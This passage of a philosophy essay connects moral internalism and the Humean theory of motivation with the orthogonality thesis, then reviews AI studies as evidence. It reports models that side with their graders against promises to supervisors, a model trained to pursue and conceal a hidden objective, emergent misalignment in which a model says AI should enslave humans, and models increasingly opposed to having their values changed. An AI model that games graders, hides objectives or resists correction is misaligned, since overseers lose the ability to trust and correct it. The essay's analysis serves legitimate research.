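In Roskies's model, thinking about right and wrong normally activates the brain's systems for emotion and motivation through the ventromedial cortex. The patients' damage to that region breaks the connection. She concludes that moral beliefs usually motivate people because of how the brain is wired. She adds that causal connections are contingent, so moral beliefs do not motivate intrinsically.

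Shoemaker's view that causal laws are metaphysically necessary would not help an internalist resist this conclusion. The patients live under our laws of nature, so if even one of them makes a moral judgement with no motivation, then moral judgement is possible without motivation, whether or not those laws are necessary.

An internalist can more plausibly dispute what the judgement includes. Roskies assumes that it is complete before any signal reaches the emotional systems. On Prinz's view, the emotional response is part of the judgement, so breaking the connection removes that part. What remains in the patients would resemble a moral judgement in its words and reasoning but lack its nature. Both views fit the same brain scans. As Salmon argued about water, discovering how something is composed doesn't settle which of its features are essential.

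Antti Kauppinen thinks that experiments in psychology and neuroscience have little bearing on the debate, because he takes internalism to be a conceptual claim. According to Björklund and colleagues, he also worries that researchers' conceptual commitments will determine how they interpret the data. The disputes over Cholbi's arguments and over psychopaths suggest that the worry is justified. *In the Thick of Moral Motivation* concludes that the opposition between internalism and externalism is false and arises from an ambiguity between "thick" and "thin" belief. Roughly, a thin belief is just taking something to be true, while a thick belief also involves some emotional commitment to it. The patients might then have thin moral beliefs but not thick ones, and the two sides would give different answers because they were asking about different things.

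### Planets, and what a necessity is about

The philosopher Jon Tresan gives an example to show why a necessary truth may tell us little about the things it concerns. Necessarily, if something is a planet, it orbits a star. This is because we don't count an object as a planet, on this use of the word, unless it orbits a star, and not because anything in a planet's nature forces it to orbit. If a passing star pulled Neptune out of the solar system, Neptune would stop being a planet, but it would still be the same ball of gas and ice.

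It might be necessary that moral judgements come with motivation just because we don't call a state a moral judgement unless motivation accompanies it. The state itself could be an ordinary belief with no power to move anyone. Philosophers call a necessity *de dicto* if it attaches to a whole statement and *de re* if it attaches to the thing itself. Tresan argues that people's reluctance to credit an unmotivated person with moral opinions supports only *de dicto* internalism, since it shows how we classify people's states of mind rather than what those states can do.

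Yann Wilhelm applied this distinction to Prinz's work. Prinz's evidence concerns moral judgements themselves, so Wilhelm suggested that he defend only *de re* internalism and drop his *de dicto* claims, which are about the concept. Prinz (2015), in *Should Metaethical Naturalists Abandon de dicto Internalism and Cognitivism?*, welcomes the suggestion but describes a way to keep the *de dicto* claim too. He thinks of concepts as rough tools for sorting things, which people improve as they learn more. A "robust conceptual truth" still follows from a concept after this improvement. If science shows that moral judgements are motivating, the improved concept of moral judgement will include motivation, and the *de dicto* claim will also be true.

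This is a reasonable account of how concepts change, but it doesn't provide the kind of necessity that Kripke described. Prinz takes the *de re* claim to be that moral judgements do in fact motivate, which leaves open whether they could have failed to. He also takes metaphysical necessities to depend on what concepts entail, whereas in Kripke's examples they depend on the natures of things. Improving the concept of a planet, for example, doesn't affect whether a planet could leave its star.

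### The Humean theory and other possible agents

Bostrom notes that the Humean theory of motivation would support the orthogonality thesis. If the theory holds for every possible agent, no superintelligence could give up making paperclips merely because it learned some fact, including a moral one. But Humeans disagree about whether the theory covers all possible agents.

Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, says that some Humeans regard the theory as a conceptual truth about action. He defends it only for the actions that human beings can perform, and says in a footnote that he thinks it isn't a necessary truth. His version first claims that an action requires a desire and no other mental state except a belief about how to satisfy that desire. It also claims that reasoning can change our desires only if it starts from a desire. For example, you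 can reason your way to wanting to go to the café if you want coffee and believe that the café sells it, but not from beliefs alone.

Much of Sinhababu's evidence comes from how people feel when they deliberate. Besides causing actions, a desire directs our attention and makes us pleased when what we want becomes more likely. Some desires are aversions, which bring relief when we satisfy them and anxiety when we expect to fail. Sinhababu argues that facts like these explain the feeling of acting from obligation more simply than theories on which a moral belief motivates by itself. That may be right about people, but we can infer little from this evidence about a machine that has no such feelings. Sinhababu also allows that there could be agents whose moral beliefs motivate them on their own.

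One could extend the theory to all possible agents by using "desire" for any state that can combine with a belief to cause an action. This would make the theory harder to refute, but also much less informative. If some moral belief moved a machine to act, we would say the machine had acquired a desire, and the theory would still be true. But it would leave open whether a paperclip maker could acquire such a desire by learning more.

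Bostrom gives three reasons why the orthogonality thesis could be true even if the Humean theory is false:

- An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs motivate it to do.
- High intelligence might not bring any beliefs that motivate on their own.
- Engineers might be able to build a highly intelligent system so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to a human belief or desire, and give it any final goal.

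The first reason is weaker than it looks if Sinhababu's second principle is also false, because an agent might then be able to reason its way out of an overwhelming desire for paperclips from beliefs alone and adopt other goals. Bostrom would have to explain why the desire would last. The moral realist disputes the second reason by arguing that a superintelligence would be bound to discover moral truths. The third depends on whether anyone could build such a system, which defenders of a link deny. Still, a defender of a link has to exclude all three possibilities, because the orthogonality thesis holds if at least one of them is real for each goal.

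### From moral judgement to intelligence

The patients with ventromedial damage have some bearing on Bostrom's second reason. They score normally on intelligence tests, but on Cholbi's account they lack the moral beliefs that would motivate them, and on Roskies's they have those beliefs without being motivated by them. Either way, doing well on such tests doesn't guarantee moral motivation. But these patients are nowhere near superintelligent, so a defender of a link between intelligence and final goals can still propose that it begins at some higher level of ability.

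A defender could also question whether the patients are intelligent in Bostrom's sense, which includes skill at planning. *Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths* (2017) describes people who still seem to have their intellect and practical reasoning skills but keep making poor decisions in many parts of their lives. Ordinary intelligence tests may miss something that good planning requires, perhaps something involving emotion. But even if people can't plan well without working emotions, it doesn't follow that they need any particular final goal, since ruthless businessmen have emotions too.

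Roskies proposes that people need the ventromedial cortex to acquire moral concepts but not to keep or use them. She compares it with the hippocampus, where damage leaves patients with trouble forming new memories of facts and events but spares many of those they formed before the injury. Her model suggests another way a link might hold, in which an intelligent system needs certain motivations in order to learn but can do without them afterwards. Observing that every system had those motivations while it was learning would not show that a finished system must have them.

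In one respect, intelligence should be easier to study than moral judgement. Researchers have to interpret what a patient says to decide whether he makes a moral judgement, and internalists think they should also consider his motivation. But they can test whether a system plans well by giving it problems and checking its solutions, whatever they believe about its goals. Someone who insisted that a good planner with bad goals was not "really" intelligent would only be making a claim about classification, like Tresan's claim about planets.

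The comparison calls for caution mainly because moral judgement is a far narrower capacity than intelligence. A judgement about what one ought to do is already about action, so it would not be very surprising if motivation were part of it. Intelligence is used for proving theorems, predicting the weather and finding the shortest route to the station, and none of these activities seems to require a particular final goal. The evidence about moral judgement also comes only from humans, who have similar brains, whereas a link between intelligence and goals would have to hold for every system that can plan and predict well, however it is built.

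Internalism connects a moral judgement with some motivation to act on that judgement, so people who make different moral judgements would be motivated to do different things. Most internalists add that the motivation may be weak. A superintelligence that judged paperclips to be worthless could therefore satisfy internalism by being very slightly reluctant to make them. To get from internalism to a link between intelligence and final goals that excludes paperclip makers, one would also have to show that every superintelligence judges paperclips to be worthless, and that the resulting motivation is strong enough to outweigh its other motivations.

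## What findings could reveal a link, and what studies of AI show so far

Philosophers who want to test internalism depend on rare patients, because nobody may damage a healthy brain to see whether moral motivation disappears. AI researchers, however, can try to build a highly intelligent system with a final goal that someone claims such systems can't have. They can also train the same system many times, changing one thing each time.

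### From a correlation to a necessity

Take the claim that every highly capable system has its own survival as a final goal. Evidence for it could build up in five steps:

1. Researchers find that the more capable existing systems are, the more they value survival.
2. This correlation persists when developers change the training data, the design of the system and the training method.
3. Researchers make determined attempts to build a capable system that doesn't value survival, and all of them fail.
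4. Someone discovers a mechanism that explains the failures.
5. Someone makes a good case that this mechanism is what intelligence is.

A correlation between ability and goals is weak evidence of a link on its own, because the two can have a common cause. For example, a few companies might build all the most capable systems and train them on the same texts. Researchers can remove such causes one at a time by changing the data, design and training. But even a correlation that holds through many such changes can fail when someone deliberately tries to separate ability from goals. Wild grapes have seeds in every soil and climate, yet growers who wanted seedless ones managed to produce them.

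Even a long run of failures might mean only that nobody has found the right method, as when researchers failed for decades to find a faster algorithm for 3SUM. Finding a mechanism behind the failures would make this less likely. If planning far ahead and valuing survival used the same parts of a network, so that removing one always destroyed the other, we would know why earlier attempts had failed and could predict which later ones would fail too.

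That would still show only what can happen under our laws of nature. Only the last step supports a metaphysical necessity, and experiments can't supply it because they don't reveal which features of a thing are essential to it.

### How much a failed attempt proves

Suppose we start by giving a link a probability of 0.1. If there is a link, every attempt to build the excluded agent fails. If there isn't, suppose that each attempt has a 0.5 chance of success. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a link after $n$ failures and no successes is

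$$P(\text{link} \mid n \text{ failures}) = \frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5^{\,n}}$$

| Failures | Probability of a link |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.99 |

The starting figures are invented, but they show how quickly failures could make an unlikely hypothesis the more likely one. But if the task is so hard that each attempt would have only a 0.1 chance of success even without a link, five failures raise the probability of a link to just 0.16. The formula also applies only if the attempts are independent. If five teams use the same flawed method, they may all fail because of that flaw. In the extreme case, their five failures count as one and raise the probability only to 0.18. Failures are therefore the strongest evidence for a link when the attempts use different methods and each would have had a good chance of working if there were no link.

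One clear success rules out a link at the agent's level of ability, but not a link that begins only at a higher level. A success is clear only if researchers know that the agent has the required ability and that it really has the excluded goal as a final goal. They must also fix the required ability in advance, so that a defender of the link can't raise it afterwards.

No number of failures could show whether a link is natural or metaphysical. Suppose we divide the initial 0.1 into 0.08 for a link that holds only under our laws of nature and 0.02 for one that holds in every possible world. Both hypotheses predict that every attempt will fail, because every attempt takes place under our laws. After five failures their probabilities are about 0.62 and 0.16. Each has risen almost eightfold, so the merely natural link is still four times as likely as the metaphysical one. A success would refute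 both. Changing the ratio between them would take a philosophical argument, such as one modelled on Bird's argument about salt.

### Preferences that grow more alike

The most direct evidence of a correlation comes from language models' choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models many pairs and asked which outcome in each pair the model would prefer.

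From the answers they estimated how much each model valued each outcome. They assumed that the value a model places on an outcome $x$ varies from one occasion to another around an average $\mu_x$ with variance $\sigma_x^2$. How strongly the model favours $x$ over another outcome $y$ then depends on the gap between the two averages, measured against how much the values vary:

$$d = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

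The cumulative normal distribution converts $d$ into the probability that the model chooses $x$. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, $d$ is 1 and the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. Circular preferences also became rarer, and in the largest models the probability that preferences among three outcomes were circular fell below 1%. This fits Taylor's suggestion that intelligence makes preferences more consistent, but consistency doesn't count against wanting paperclips.

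Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models valued the outcomes more similarly. They measured capability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. The pattern held across families of models, so it doesn't seem to depend on one company's design.

Mazeika and colleagues themselves suggest the obvious alternative explanation, that the models learned from overlapping data. Students who use the same textbook give more similar answers as they learn more of it, but this doesn't show that intelligence determines those answers, because the best students might converge on different ones if they used a different textbook.

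Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, found a similar convergence in a larger group of models but explained it differently. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. The advanced models clustered tightly, while smaller open-source models were more scattered. Most models differed more from even the most similar national population than any two national populations differed from each other. Zhang and colleagues attribute the convergence to alignment practices, by which developers deliberately make models into stable and controllable tools.

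On either explanation, the models' values converge because of something the models share, which developers could change. If the shared texts are responsible, equally capable models trained on very different texts should have different values. If the alignment practices are responsible, a developer with unusual aims should be able to produce a model with unusual values. If values still converged after both changes, that would be much better evidence for a link.

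Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether preferences for power grow with capability, scoring each outcome by how much power it would give an AI. Preferences for non-coercive power were moderately strong but didn't change with capability, and more capable models were more opposed to coercive power. Larger models were also more opposed to having their values changed in future. Instrumental convergence predicts this, because an agent with almost any final goal has a reason to protect that goal, so the result is not evidence of a shared final goal.

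### Values that change together

Some links are between different kinds of value, not between values and ability. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) took 17 sentences about actions ranging from very immoral to very moral and varied each across four levels of grammatical error. People's ratings of grammar and morality were almost uncorrelated (0.05), but the correlation was 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model gave a grammar score of −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages.

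The same model also confused morality with price. Its price ratings tended to be lower when the sentence mentioned the object next to a harmful act, and they followed the morality of the sentence (0.73) much more closely than the object's real price (0.24).

This coupling does not hold in every model. Closed models did not confuse morality with grammar, though some confused it with price. The confusion was unrelated to a model's number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. When Cho and colleagues interfered with the direction in the network's activity that represented morality, the ratings of grammar and price became more accurate. If the coupling were part of the models' ability, we would expect separating these kinds of value to make the ratings less accurate.

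Narrow training can also change a model's values in many areas at once. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained a capable OpenAI model to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humans. This didn't happen when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class.

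The result suggests that an engineer may be unable to change one of a model's values without changing others. Training a model to care about paperclips, for example, might change it in other ways too. But this is a limit on which goals can occur together, and a link between intelligence and final goals would have to limit which goals a highly intelligent system can have. The experiment counts slightly against a link between intelligence and good values, because a model that had behaved decently became malicious after a small amount of training and could still write code and argue.

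### Models that side with their graders

A desire for reward is a more promising candidate for a link, because developers use rewards to make models capable. During reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automated process, scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A model might learn to do what its developers want or to do whatever the grader will reward. Models that learned either goal would behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

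To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents implying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents implying the reverse. They used documents because a capable model might disbelieve a preference stated in its instructions and realise it was being tested.

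Researchers tested two copies of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a training run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the work.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
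|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also sided more with the grader against users or developers. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the models' choices changed comparatively little over the run. So the training seems to have made the models more sensitive to the grader in particular rather than more obedient in general.

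This is evidence of a correlation within one training run, which raised both the model's ability and its sensitivity to the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on a different model, so it gives little reason to doubt the result for o3. But it suggests that reinforcement learning can improve a model without making it noticeably more sensitive to its grader.

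The o3 result also doesn't establish anything about final goals. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that wants approval as an end in itself from one that seeks it to protect some other objective, for example by avoiding retraining, but their measurement doesn't separate the two. A model whose final goal was to make paperclips could produce the same numbers if it expected developers to modify it for scoring badly.

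Researchers could extend this method to separate the two by training a model on documents implying that a grader still scores its outputs, but that nobody will use the scores to change the model or decide whether to deploy it. A model that has approval as a final goal should keep trying to please the grader, while one that sought approval only for protection would have no reason to.

### Why training spreads traits it doesn't reward

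Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe a mechanism that could explain such correlations. Training multiplies the probability of each possible response by some factor $\omega$, which is above 1 for responses that become more common. Let $s$ be how much of a trait, such as flattery, a response shows. If $s$ is fixed for each response, the change in the average level of the trait, $T$, is the covariance between the two:

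$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. (The full equation has a second term, for traits measured inside the network, because the same response may come to show more or less of them.)

Suppose a model has four equally likely responses to a question, and two of them are flattering. Training multiplies the probability of correct responses by 1.2 and of wrong ones by 0.8. If the flattering responses are the correct ones, the covariance is 0.1 and the share of flattering responses rises from 50% to 60%. If they are the wrong ones, the share falls to 40%. If only one of them is correct, it stays at 50%. Training rewards correctness in all three cases, so the change in flattery depends entirely on how many of the flattering responses are correct.

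Soubki and colleagues ran a larger version of this example with 8,192 combinations of prompts and responses. They kept the reward the same and varied the correlation between the trait and good responses. The trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative, but it couldn't rise if no response showed it to begin with. They then trained a small language model on arithmetic questions with hints that were correct between 10% and 90% of the time, and rewarded only correct answers. The equation closely matched the changes in the model's tendency to follow wrong hints.

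Training can produce a correlation between a trait and capability without making it necessary. If a more capable model flatters more because the correct answers in its training happened to be flattering, a developer could remove the correlation by changing the examples. The link would be necessary only if the trait went with success in every kind of training that can produce high ability.

Reward-seeking might come close to this. A habit that helps with one kind of task may be useless for another, but asking what the grader wants is useful wherever there is a grader. *Physics of RL* develops this idea in a toy mathematical model and hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it starts out very rare, provided the training is diverse enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written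 with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make traits more common. Such measurements could help test hypotheses like this one, since most arguments about how traits spread have so far been qualitative.

If high general intelligence requires varied training, and varied training always produces reward-seekers, then intelligence and final goals are linked. The weak point is the claim that it always does, because models with different final goals can score equally well in training. Suppose one model's final goal is to get reward, another's is to do what its developers intend, and a third's is to make paperclips, and the third expects to make more of them later if it scores well now. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, all three give the same high-scoring responses. The covariance between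 their final goals and their success is then zero, so training does not favour one over another.

In practice the covariance might not be exactly zero. The paperclip maker has to work out why a good score serves its goal, which takes time and leaves room for mistakes, and graders sometimes reward things that developers don't want. Both would give the reward-seeker an advantage in training, but such an advantage makes some final goals more common without making the others impossible.

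It is also hard to predict what an agent will pursue outside the situations it trained in. Brown and Young (2026) studied this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using over 100 sequences of training tasks and more than 250 new environments. They note that reinforcement learning agents often pursue unintended goals in unfamiliar surroundings. We need work of this kind to find out whether a coupling persists when the training history changes. To test a link that applies only to much more capable systems, the work would have to cover those systems.

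### Attempts to pull ability and goals apart

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately gave a capable language model an odd objective. They trained it to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when users wouldn't want it, and to conceal this objective. For example, the model believed that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams who hadn't been told the objective investigated the model, and three of them uncovered it.

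The model could still write recipes and computer code, so the objective did not ruin its abilities. But the experiment was designed to test detection methods. A better test of a link would train one copy of a model to have a goal that the link excludes and another to have an ordinary goal, then compare how well they perform on hard problems that neither has seen.

Zhang and colleagues come closer to such a comparison. They steered models towards chosen values with prompts, or with further training where prompts weren't enough, and report that this did not reduce the models' general capabilities. That counts against the idea that models must have the narrow set of values they found in advanced models in order to be capable. But the changes were between values that people commonly hold, such as tradition and achievement, so they are poor evidence about a goal as strange as making paperclips.

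In the toy project *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, choose its own reward from 0 to 9 after each answer. Zhong ran the training 60 times, with two versions of the question about reward but the same starting model and the same prompts in the same order. Some of the resulting models claimed to have feelings, one professed love of the universe and another became a Party loyalist. If a model's level of ability determined its outlook, the models should have turned out more alike. But a persona is not a final goal, and at least one run ended in "hyphenated word salad", so the models did not all keep their abilities.

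None of these experiments produced a highly capable agent that wants only paperclips, so none counts as a clear success, in terms of the earlier calculation, against a link that rules out such agents. They do make such a link less plausible. Developers have used ordinary methods to change models' objectives in several directions, so anyone defending the link needs a reason to expect that changing them toward paperclips would fail.

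### The frame problem

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, and that separating intelligence from values would cripple any intelligence. If this is right, we already know why attempts to build a superintelligent paperclip maker would fail.

The argument begins with the number of possibilities an agent could consider. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each turn and 60 turns has $30^{60}$, or about $4 \times 10^{88}$, possible sequences of moves. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take $10^{2000}$ forms. No computer could examine all of these, and the real world offers far more possibilities than chess. AI researchers call this the frame problem. An agent can cope only by ignoring almost everything, and on this view its values determine what is relevant.

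Language models learn what is relevant from human texts. As they learn which words are likely to come next, they also pick up the values of the people who wrote those texts. A model asked to finish a sentence about killing innocent people will almost certainly condemn it. A model asked how to maximise paperclip production generates plausible next steps, which don't include using people as raw material. The paper concludes that a system forced to judge everything by its effect on the number of paperclips would lose these filters, face the combinatorial explosion again, and be less creative and adaptable, even in making paperclips.

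The part about human texts depends on how people train these models. The paper assumes that the people who wrote the texts follow conventional ethical norms. A model trained on other texts would find different things plausible, and the experiment with insecure code shows that even a little extra training can make a model propose things that most authors would condemn. So this part of the argument explains why present language models tend to have human values, but it gives no reason to think every capable system must have them.

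The frame problem is more general, since every agent with limited computing power has to ignore most possibilities. But chess, the paper's own example, shows that an agent can do this with a single goal. Chess programs beat every human without examining $10^{88}$ sequences of moves. They judge positions only by how likely they are to lead to a win, and look further only at the better ones. A paperclip maker would also need a sense of which situations tend to lead to more paperclips. It would have to value a great many things instrumentally, such as steel, electricity and accurate maps, but it would not need a second final goal.

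The paper objects that nobody could list everything that might obstruct a plan to make paperclips, from hurricanes and rust to nesting birds. That is true, but existing paperclip factories operate without such a list and fix problems, such as a leaking roof, as they arise. An agent can likewise be very effective, and very dangerous, without removing every possible obstacle.

One could reply that chess is a closed world with fixed rules, while an agent in the open world needs many independent values to notice what matters. This is a reasonable hypothesis, and researchers could test the paper's prediction that a single overriding goal would make a language model less capable. If determined attempts to build a capable model with such a goal failed, and failed more badly on more open-ended tasks, the frame problem might explain why. But an agent's many independent values need not be good ones,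 since a network of criminals has many independent values and adapts very well.

The argument would also establish at most a natural necessity. How much computing an agent can do depends on the laws of physics, so an agent in a world with different laws might not face the problem.

In one respect the paper counts against a link. It describes language models as remarkably intelligent but says that, unlike organisms, they take their goals from their users and have no drive to survive. If so, intelligence does not require survival as a final goal, and the same model can work for a doctor or a blackmailer. The paper also recommends guardrails against criminal requests, which would be unnecessary if the models' intelligence already excluded criminal goals.

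### Systems that may have no final goals

All this evidence would matter less if language models had no final goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* takes roughly this view, attributing "acquired preferences" to them rather than inherent values. The preferences that Mazeika and colleagues measured might then be only patterns in how models answer a certain kind of question. A model gives up nothing by choosing "A" over "B", and people can answer a questionnaire consistently without revealing their final goals.

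Some evidence suggests that the preferences do more than this. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their most valued option more than 60% of the time. This still concerns what a model says, and by Armstrong's informal rule for goals, a better test would put a model in many situations where it has to act and check whether it keeps producing the same outcome. Højmark and colleagues' experiment is closer to this, because the models acted on their beliefs by breaking or keeping a promise. But the researchers expect reward-seeking to vary with context. A model might think about graders when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation, which would be odd if approval were its final goal.

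If language models really have no final goals, evidence about them supports neither side on whether there is a link that rules out making paperclips as an intelligent system's final goal. But it would count against a different proposed link, that every intelligent system has at least one final goal. That claim seemed to follow from Schroeder's theory of desire together with a reward-based account of intelligence, but it would be false if language models are intelligent. Its defender would have to say that they aren't, or that they have final goals after all.

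The evidence also covers a limited range of ability. Mazeika and colleagues studied models from early 2025 or before, and developers have since released much more capable ones. A link that begins only at a level of ability no system has reached would be consistent with every experiment so far.

Successes at lower levels can still count against such a link. Suppose we divide ability into ten levels, with the top one far above any existing system. Suppose also that the probability of a link is 0.1 and that a link would be equally likely to begin at any level, so each level gets 0.01. Clear successes at the six lowest levels would rule out a link that begins at any of those, leaving 0.04 for the other four levels and 0.9 for no link. The probability of a link would then fall from 0.1 to 0.04/0.94, or about 0.043.

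This depends on having been unsure where the link begins. Someone already convinced that it begins at the tenth level wouldn't change their mind because of successes at the sixth. We could fairly ask why they chose that level, since the studies of existing models don't provide a reason.
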